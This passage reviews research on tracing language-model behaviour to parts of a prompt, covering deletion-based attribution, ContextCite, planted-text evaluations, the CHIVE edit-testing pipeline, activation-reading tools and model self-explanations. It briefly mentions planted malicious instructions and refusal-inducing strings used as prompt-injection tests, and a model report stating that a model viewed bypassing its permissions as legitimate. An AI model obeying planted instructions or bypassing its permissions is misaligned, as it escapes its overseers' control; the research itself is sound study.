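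**Toxicity.** The study sampled 100 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and explained the prompts whose continuations were most often toxic, using a threshold of 5 in 100. When a behaviour is rare, chance can make an irrelevant word look like an explanation. If a prompt's true rate is 6%, the score has a 28% chance of falling below 5 even when the masked word makes no difference. In the published example with a score of 6, masking any of the five words listed for OLMo gave a score of 0 or 1, which is harder to attribute to chance.

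The explanations were meant to help testers provoke toxic output. OLMo produced toxic text 3.0% of the time when prompts were built around five random words from the explanations, compared with 2.3% when the words came from the most toxic prompts. With 100 samples of each and the reported spread, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations helped.

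**Sentiment.** The units were sentences in long story prompts, and the behaviour was a negative average sentiment over ten stories. Explanations averaged more than two sentences, compared with barely more than one word in the other two studies. One prompt contained "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" and "Any use of coercion against a person's dog is immoral". The search accepted neither sentence alone, but masking both lowered the negative-sentiment score on Llama from 0.96 to 0.00. The sentences mean nearly the same thing, so this looks like redundancy in a real prompt.

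Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered OLMo's average negative score only slightly more than paraphrasing the same number of random sentences. The score fell from 0.39 to 0.28 in the first case and to 0.31 in the second. Nearly a third of the random sentences were also in the explanations, which narrows the gap, but a difference of 0.03 is small next to standard deviations of about 0.35.

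### Fixing the size of the set

*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar problem. In the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", deleting "doctor" or "patient" alone changes the story little, because the model can infer one from the other. Scoring the words one at a time ranks "his" as the most important.

JoPA fixes the number of tokens to mask, usually three, and looks for the combination that most reduces the probability of the original response. It computes one gradient and masks the three tokens with the largest gradients. It then tries swapping a masked token for an unmasked one, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if the response becomes less likely. One search took about 15 seconds.

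Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets, with two 7-billion-parameter models. On news texts with Llama-2, masking JoPA's three tokens reduced the response's per-token probability to 60% of its original level. Masking the three tokens ranked highest by single deletion left it at 91%, and masking three random tokens left it at 94%. JoPA has an advantage on this measure because it chooses tokens to produce that drop. Newly generated responses also differed more from the originals after JoPA's masking, though the gap was tiny on counselling questions with the other model, Vicuna (a similarity of 0.620 against 0.627).

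Given enough swaps, JoPA will reach a set that no single swap can improve, but it could miss the best set when words are redundant. Suppose JoPA may mask two words and has chosen "his" and "story". Masking "doctor" instead of "his" makes the original response more likely, because "patient" is still visible, so JoPA rejects the swap. It never tries masking "doctor" and "patient" together unless the gradient puts one of them in the starting set. The fixed size is also a limitation, since a set of three may contain a token that contributes nothing.

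### Searching for sufficient sets

Journalists who use a language model to extract officers' names from police records need to check its answers, and one file can run to 35 pages. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a program that gives them a few sentences to read instead. It looks for a small part of the text from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question.

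BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the answer returns, switching to a binary search if about eight blocks are not enough. Then it removes sentences, starting from the end and doubling the number it tries to remove after each success. It repeats this until it can't remove any sentence without losing the answer. Delta debugging, a software-testing method, shrinks an input that crashes a program in much the same way.

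In tests on five collections of 500 questions each, the final sets contained 3% to 11% of the text. Finding a set cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. The sets always reproduced the answer, because BLIP checks each one before returning it. When Lin and colleagues asked models to name the sentences behind their own answers, those sentences reproduced the answer only 53% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

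The guarantee covers only the removal of one sentence at a time. If sentence 1 alone gives the answer, sentences 1 and 2 do not, and sentences 1, 2 and 3 do, BLIP can stop at three sentences when one would have been enough. This seems to be uncommon. For about 97% to 99% of the questions tested, depending on the model, Lin and colleagues found a way to go from the full text to the small set by removing one sentence at a time, with every set along the way still giving the answer.

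A more serious limitation is that a sufficient set may reproduce an answer without supporting it. If the question is when a paper appeared, an entry from the same year in its reference list is enough. If the task is to average the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone gives the right result. For someone debugging a system prompt, a sufficient set is a short prompt that reproduces the problem, but it is a poor guide to what to delete. Applied to the bank's three lines, BLIP's removal step would drop G, then R, and return U, but deleting U alone would not help.

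### Several sets and "the cause"

BLIP would return R instead of U if it processed the bank's lines in the opposite order. Nothing about the model or the prompt favours either result. Lin and colleagues also offer a version that searches for several sets so that the user can judge which ones support the answer, but it is not guaranteed to find them all.

A prompt can also have many removal sets. For OLMo's political headlines, Goethals and colleagues' algorithm found an average of 4.8 explanations per headline out of a maximum of five, so many headlines probably had more. Removal sets can also overlap. On Llama, masking the "infringement" sentence together with a question about where rights come from also removed the negative sentiment. Someone shown only one of these results could easily mistake it for the cause of the gloomy stories, when several deletions would have worked.

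Sometimes a search finds no set of spans whose deletion brings the score below the threshold, as when a model leans to the right whatever the headline. Goethals and colleagues note that this suggests the lean comes from the model rather than the prompt.

"The cause" therefore makes sense only after someone has set a threshold and said whether it means the text to delete to stop the behaviour or the text that is enough to produce it. Even then, there may be several answers. Several sufficient sets make a repair harder, because the edit has to break every one. With several removal sets, the developer can choose which to delete. In the conjunction example, the bank could stop the disclosures by deleting either "Follow the policy for verified callers" or "Treat every caller as verified". The two deletions lower the disclosure rate equally, but the first also removes the policy that the assistant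 needs for callers who have proved their identity.

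## Checking whether the scores are right

There are no known correct attribution scores for a real prompt. Researchers check scores either by using them to predict the effects of further deletions or by building a prompt in which they already know what matters.

### Predicting further deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate ContextCite with two tests. The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k highest-scoring spans together and records how much less likely the original response R becomes:

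top-k drop = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without the top k spans)

A larger drop means that the method picked more influential spans.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) comes from research that traces predictions to training examples, and it uses all the scores. The tester removes a random set of spans from the prompt, adds up the scores of the spans that remain, and measures the probability of R. After repeating this for several random sets, the tester computes the LDS as the rank correlation between the sums and the measured probabilities. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

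The bank's prompt provides a small example. U and R each encourage the assistant to disclose account numbers and duplicate each other's effect, while G forbids disclosure. Suppose the disclosure rates are the probabilities of one fixed reply that gives away a number, and the LDS covers all eight versions of the prompt:

| Score | Top-1 drop | Top-2 drop | LDS | Predicted fall in disclosures from deleting U |
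|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 2.71 | 0.57 | 0 points |
| Add-one-in | 0 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 50 points |
| Shapley value | 0 | 2.71 | 0.86 | 21.3 points |
| Linear surrogate | 0 | 2.71 | 0.86 | 19.5 points |

All four rules rank U and R above G. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.30, so the top-1 drop is zero. Deleting both lowers it to 0.02, so the top-2 drop is log(0.30/0.02) = 2.71. Leave-one-out gets the full top-2 drop even though it scored both at zero, because this test uses only the order of the spans.

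The LDS separates the rules, but it ranks leave-one-out last, even though leave-one-out is the only rule that correctly predicts what deleting U will do. Its scores predict the other versions poorly, giving the same value for all four prompts that contain G, when the real rates run from 0.02 to 0.30.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples each of questions about Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), and news articles to summarize (CNN DailyMail). They scored each sentence of the responses separately and deleted the top one, three or five sources. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradient norms and a measure of semantic similarity, and it improved further with up to 256. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another small open model. ContextCite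 also did better in a smaller test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out deletes each span on its own and ranks the spans by the result. Other methods can only do better on larger deletions or on the LDS.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, includes a later comparison on the same three collections with three models. ContextCite had the highest LDS every time, between 0.77 and 0.97. AttriBoT, the fast approximation of leave-one-out, scored between 0.75 and 0.94. On the top-1 drop, ContextCite did better with Llama 3 8B and AttriBoT with both Qwen models. TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context, had an LDS of only 0.11 to 0.56.

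### Why these tests are partly circular

Trinh and colleagues argue that such tests favour methods that resemble them. The top-1 drop repeats the calculation behind leave-one-out. The LDS draws random subsets, and ContextCite fits its weights to random subsets. TokenShapley doesn't delete anything, so we can't tell from these tests whether its low LDS means that its scores are poor or that they measure something other than the effect of deletion.

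The same problem affects testing whether the scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. Shapley values always pass. The bank's leave-one-out scores fail, even though they correctly give the effect of deleting U.

The test is only partly circular. Predictions about new deletions can be wrong, so a low LDS reveals a surrogate that fits badly. Predicting deletions is also the right task for someone who plans to delete text. But a high LDS can't show that deletion was the right thing to study, because the scores and the test share the same assumptions. For example, both use the probability of one exact reply to measure apologising, so the LDS can be high even if that measure is poor.

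The details of the test can also determine which method ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on what replaces the removed input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies another problem, in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its score and mask the rest. In a 100-word text, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60 words, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about 30. The first method may do better simply because it keeps more of the text.

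They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected share of retained words the same for every method. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.4. After this correction, no method was consistently best at picking words sufficient to reproduce the model's output.

### Planting text whose effect is known

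Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution without further deletions. They hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long passage of unrelated text and asked the model for the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they scored every token of the prompt and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that goes to the system prompt, the planted sentence and the question. Since the rest of the prompt is irrelevant by design, the ideal hit ratio is 100%.

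| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 17.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| TDD (shifts in token predictions) | 15.6% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| AtMan (altered attention to each token) | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
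| AT2 (weighted attention heads) | 21.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| ABO (Zhang and colleagues' own method) | 41.8% | 18.8% | 15.4% |

Every existing method gave most of the credit to irrelevant text, often to punctuation and common words such as "the". ABO adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives and searches for small biases that make the answer likely. ABO did better than the existing methods but still gave more than half the credit to irrelevant text.

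These figures may understate how useful the methods are. A 10,000-token prompt has only about 72 relevant tokens, so tiny scores on the others add up to a large total. If the total score were spread evenly over all tokens, the relevant text would get a share proportional to its length. On Mistral, AT2 gave it 2.8 times that share at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000, so by this measure AT2 did better on longer prompts.

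In a second experiment that supports the same conclusion, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the tokens from a set of question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B then answered 79.6% of the questions correctly when they used gradient norms to choose the tokens, compared with 45.5% for the equal-score baseline. Scores with many small errors can still be good enough for finding the right instruction, but not for reading as percentages of responsibility.

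Other planted-text tests covered ContextCite and plain leave-one-out, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Wang and colleagues, who planted malicious instructions in long documents, did further runs with different models. In those runs, 62% to 85% of the passages that ContextCite selected contained planted text. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own test, ContextCite ranked the planted attack first in 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 automatically generated ones.

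One of the misses shows that the answer key can be wrong. Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, apparently because of a planted string designed to cause refusals. ContextCite instead gave its highest score to a sentence from the original article, about a protester who set himself on fire. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the planted string, the model still refused.

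Planted text is also easy to find, because it usually determines the whole answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a similarly easy test, which joins a story passage to a science passage and includes a question that can be answered only from the science passage. A method that passes such a test may still miss an empathy line that raises the apology rate from 60% to 80%.

### When the model already knows what the text says

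The planted password works as a test because the model can't have learned it in training. Real prompts often repeat things the model has learned, so a low score could mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that it duplicates what the model learned in training.

Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning them on one collection of passages and not on another. They matched each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with three relevant passages from each collection. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the models answered without any passages to read, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen 3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

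Before comparing the two versions of each model, they checked the attribution methods on the original version. They measured whether the k highest-scoring passages were sufficient and necessary for correct answers, rather than for one exact response:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

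Suppose a model gets 40% right with no passages, 80% with all six, 70% with only the top two and 60% without the top two. The top two have a sufficiency of 0.75 and a necessity of 0.50. High sufficiency with low necessity suggests redundancy. The largest model, Qwen 3 32B, showed this pattern. The top three passages chosen by TracLLM, the group-by-group search, had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44, and ContextCite's top three had 0.78 and 0.19.

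On Llama 3 8B, the passage TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 0.50 and a necessity of 0.75, while ContextCite's had 0.38 for both. Small differences between these scores probably mean little, because they may rest on very few questions. For three of the four methods, every value reported for this model is a multiple of one eighth, after rounding. That would happen if the model answered only about eight more questions correctly with the passages than without them.

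For their main result, Trinh and colleagues compared how each method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. Agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 on Llama 3 8B, and between 0.34 and 0.56 across all three models. With their settings, two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33, so on Llama the old ranking barely predicted the new one. However, they didn't compare these results with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the reshuffling may come from noise in the scores or from fine-tuning in general.

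Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show which passages the model had already learned. They labelled low-scoring passages as learned and high-scoring ones as new. The best method was right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and changing the cutoff didn't help.

This second result is less surprising given that the test used only questions the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so the model needed neither the learned passages nor the new ones. The correct labels also record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used it.

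### Whether a low score is a mistake

Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated the problem and did not consider it an error. ContextCite measures what caused a response, so if the model has already learned a fact and doesn't rely on the text, the text should get a low score. On this view, the rankings should change after fine-tuning because each passage's effect has changed. Trinh and colleagues instead expect a passage that supports the answer to keep its rank whether or not the model has learned its content.

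The reply is right if the question is only what this text changed, since a shop that deletes a sentence with no effect will see no difference in its assistant's answers. But the reply also depends on the model not having relied on the text, and a low score can't show that. The model may have read the answer from the prompt and used its memory only once the sentence was gone. The sentence and the model's memory are then two copies of the same information, like U and R in the bank's prompt, except that one copy is in the weights, where no edit to the prompt can delete it.

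Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) give evidence that this happens in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. They made sure that only one source was available in each training example, either by removing from a passage a name that the model knew or by leaving in a name that it didn't know. The best versions scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on unseen examples. When the prompt and memory could each supply the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. In many of those cases, deleting the passage would presumably have left the answer unchanged.

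The 87.1% figure may be too high. When Brink and colleagues put the correct answer in an unrelated passage, the classifier's score fell to 0.72, so the classifier may partly be detecting whether the answer appears in the prompt. Still, it attributed 92% of answers to memory when the passage was irrelevant, so it wasn't just reacting to the presence of a passage.

The distinction matters when the model or the facts change. If the model would state the shop's returns policy correctly without being given it, deleting the policy from the prompt has no measurable effect today. But the assistant will need that line if the shop switches to a model that would state a different policy.

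### Checks for a real prompt

Someone who has scored the shop's prompt can run three checks without access to the model's internals.

Rerunning the top deletion checks whether it came first by chance, but scoring every span again with new samples shows how far to trust the whole list. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, about half of the variation between spans is due to chance. For a surrogate, the second run should use new random subsets as well as new replies.

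**Planting a line with a known effect tests the scoring method.** Adding "Begin every reply with an apology" should raise the apology rate, and the method should rank that line near the top. If the rate is already 80%, the line can add at most 20 points, so a prompt with a lower rate makes a clearer test. Planting the line twice shows whether the method misses duplicates. Planting several irrelevant sentences, such as "The shop's logo is a green kite", gives a baseline for comparison. If their scores range from −9 to 11 points, a score of 10 for a real instruction is weak evidence that the instruction has an effect.

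One way to check the scores is to compare two scoring rules. Leave-one-out and add-one-in work well for this because they test each line in very different surroundings. Both should use the same measure of apologising, the same replacement text and the same number of replies, since a difference in any of these may also make the scores disagree. Any disagreement that remains suggests that lines act together, as U and R do.

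Even when the two rules agree, a line in the prompt may duplicate what the model learned in training. Suppose the prompt gives customers 30 days to return an item, and the model would have answered 30 days anyway. Removing the line changes nothing, and neither does adding it to a minimal prompt, so both rules score it at zero. Changing "30" to "45" can show whether the model uses the line. If the assistant starts telling customers 45 days, it does. If it keeps telling them 30, the line isn't controlling the answer, which is a problem for the shop that neither score revealed.

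## Rewording the prompt to test an explanation

Changing "30" to "45" in the returns policy tests the hypothesis that the assistant takes the number from the prompt. Deleting a line can show whether it matters, but a targeted edit can test a proposed reason why.

The same approach works for the apologies. Suppose someone blames them on the word "frustration" in the empathy line. If that explanation is right, changing "Show empathy for the customer's frustration" to "Show empathy for the customer" should reduce the apologies, while changing the "Sorry" that opens each sample conversation to "Hello" should make little difference. If the second edit stops the apologies and the first doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

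### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a measure called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation is good if it helps people predict how the model will respond to changed inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does say so, the explanation counts as good, even though penguins cannot fly.

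The main score is precision:

precision = changed questions where the reader's prediction matches the model's answer / changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer

A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between those changed questions, so explanations that apply to more varied cases score higher.

In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it would not be hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually correct but gave the wrong idea of how the model behaves. Across yes/no questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to give explanations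 that people like may not improve it.

Precision can also overstate an explanation's value when the answers are easy to guess without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If someone who has read the shop's prompt and one reply can predict the effect of seven edits out of ten, and the explanation raises this to nine, its measured benefit is only two edits. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the measured benefit also depends on how the researchers construct the changed questions.

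### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Evaluating explanations this way takes many real behaviours, each with edits whose effects someone has measured. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the work with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which one language model runs experiments on another. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model responds to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
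2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures the change in the behaviour rate.
4. **Verify.** A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

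The yes/no question stays the same throughout, and a separate model applies it to every response, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour halfway through to suit its explanation. A complete investigation costs one to two dollars in model fees, excluding the cost of running the target model. The evaluation runs averaged about $1.90, including $0.96 for experiments and $0.75 for verification.

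Some of the causes would be hard to guess. In one task, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value of a setting in a different tool, and changing the default ended the behaviour. In another case, a model invented a file name because its system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Deletion alone would have found the second cause, if someone had thought to delete a formatting rule.

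### The randomNum case

Other causes are out of reach of deletion. One user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which computes

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. randomNum(10, 2) multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, which leaves the calculation unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

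The investigator tried other edits too:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
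| A request to look for bugs | 43% |

The two names cause many errors only when they appear together. If the neutral names count as absences, the interaction between the two names is 87 − 7 − 17 + 3 = 66 points. "Upper" and "lower" also cause many errors, which suggests that Gemma treats the names as the limits of the range instead of following the arithmetic.

Deleting the rest of the script shows that the cause lies in the function. But deleting the function removes what Gemma is describing, so the error would disappear whatever its cause. Deleting only "max" breaks the code. The parameters need names, so the way to test the names is to try others. Masking them with blanks might have stopped the error, but it wouldn't have shown that "upper" and "lower" also cause it.

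### Confounded edits

A deliberate edit can change more than intended. Suppose the shop replaces its empathy line with "Answer in one short sentence", and the apologies stop. The cause could be the missing empathy line or the new length limit, which leaves less room for an apology. Adding the length limit while keeping the empathy line would show whether the limit alone stops the apologies.

CHIVE's investigator sometimes tested several factors at once, or made accidental changes while editing a long conversation. To catch this, Karvonen and colleagues had another model compare the original and edited prompts without seeing the results. It described the difference and flagged edits that changed several things. This check removed about 10% of the cases, and a second check removed a similar share. In the second, an agent redid each edit from its description alone, and Karvonen and colleagues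 kept the case only if the effect recurred. This guards against effects that depend on one exact wording of the edit.

The strictest filter removed vague mechanisms. For example, small changes to a prompt might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna, but even if the effect were real, nobody could be expected to predict it.

### Why the written explanations are not the answer key

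Each investigation ends with an explanation written by a language model. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth instead.

Each investigation provides up to four claims. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Claims in between are excluded to allow for chance error in rates measured from only 30 responses. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth testing.

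The report on randomNum shows why this caution is sensible. It lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma tries to be helpful by not pointing out a bug, because Gemma still made the error 43% of the time when asked to look for bugs. Yet that request halved the error rate, and under the rule for claims, a drop of 44 points would make the explanation neither true nor false. The report also says that the explanatory comment barely reduced the error rate, but with 30 responses to each version, the results are compatible with anything from a small rise to a drop of about 33 points.

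### Whether reading a model's activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label. In earlier tests, all three had helped investigators find hidden quirks that researchers had trained into a model.

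A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times. The score is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, known as the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
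|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the conversation, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with different limits on tool use.

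The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but left out the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. For only three claims (0.6%) did the output explicitly state that the feature caused the behaviour. In the Twitch case, the real cause was simple copying, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. This led the predictor to the wrong explanation, that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and its probability that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

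This may be why the same tools did well on hidden quirks. A trained-in quirk can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

One defence of such tools is that they suggest hypotheses. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. If that is typical, someone debugging a prompt can easily think of possible causes, and the hard part is telling which one is right.

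In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues qualify the negative result. Anyone who can sample from the model can run the edit, so these particular questions don't require a tool. The tools are meant for cases with no clean experiment, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. They add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, like coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations.

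Anthropic, where three of the four authors work, uses such tools in its reports on new models, often to support claims about what a model believed. One report said that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim, though not a prediction about an edit, is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had not seen this as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". The test also excluded tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment itself.

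### Asking the model

Asking the model why it did something takes even less work, but the answer may be wrong. CHIVE gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to write a story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced the count to 4 of 30, so its position mattered far more than its popularity.

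Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested how three models explained their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. Each model scored how much each field of the records had influenced its decision, and proposed a change that would reverse it. Rewording the request often changed the explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the field rankings from differently worded requests often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, while for ChatGPT-5 the correlation averaged about 0.6. The scores and the proposed changes also disagreed. Only about a third of the fields that ChatGPT-5 proposed to change were among those it had scored highest.

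Models are also poor at judging how large an edit is needed to reverse their answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when models are asked for such an edit, they usually give one that works but changes far more than necessary, and when asked for the smallest one, they usually give one that is too small to work. Better-looking explanations may not be more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model to identify its evidence before editing produced smaller edits that matched human judgements better but reflected the model's decisions less well.

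*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that self-explanations consistently helped observers predict a model's behaviour, but untrained models' explanations did not help on CHIVE's cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, since the positive result came from classifying structured data and theirs came from unusual behaviour in open-ended responses. An assistant that apologises too often is closer to CHIVE's cases.

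A model's explanations of its own output can help narrow the search for a cause even when they are unreliable. Teofili and colleagues found that methods that alter the records and rerun the model gave much more trustworthy explanations, but required many runs. Their hybrid, Ellmer, prompts the model for explanations in three different ways, keeps the features that appear most often, and tests only those. This worked about as well as full testing, with as little as a tenth of the computation. The shop could do the same with the lines of its prompt, though it would risk missing a cause that never appears in the model's explanations, such as the order of a list.

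### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Training can make these reports more accurate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained the model to predict whether its answer would change, and to what. It got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training, when it rarely predicted any change.

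Training a model on explanations of its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the model might learn to describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They trained models on explanations of their original behaviour while penalising them for drifting away from it. The models still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models' explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the models drifted further and described their old behaviour better than their new behaviour.

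A planted hint is a much easier target than a real prompt, since there is one known cue and one possible effect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of CHIVE claims about their own behaviour, with no planted hints, and then tested them on hints. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, almost always answered "Yes" when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion about a moral dispute, it said "Yes" in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. For hints in exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, rarely said "Yes" when the hint hadn't mattered, but it recognised only 11% of the influential opinions and 45% of the influential exam hints.

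On new CHIVE claims, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the conversation. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the trained models confidently proposed specific experiments and often predicted the wrong outcomes.

### Whether a model has inside knowledge

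A model trained to predict itself might use information that no outsider has, or it might simply learn its own habits from the examples. To find out, researchers train a second model on the same data to predict the first. In the hint experiment, Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B predicted them correctly only 58.1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama and the same Qwen model on CHIVE's more varied claims and found no advantage in either direction. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn its general habits first, which takes more data when the behaviours are more varied.

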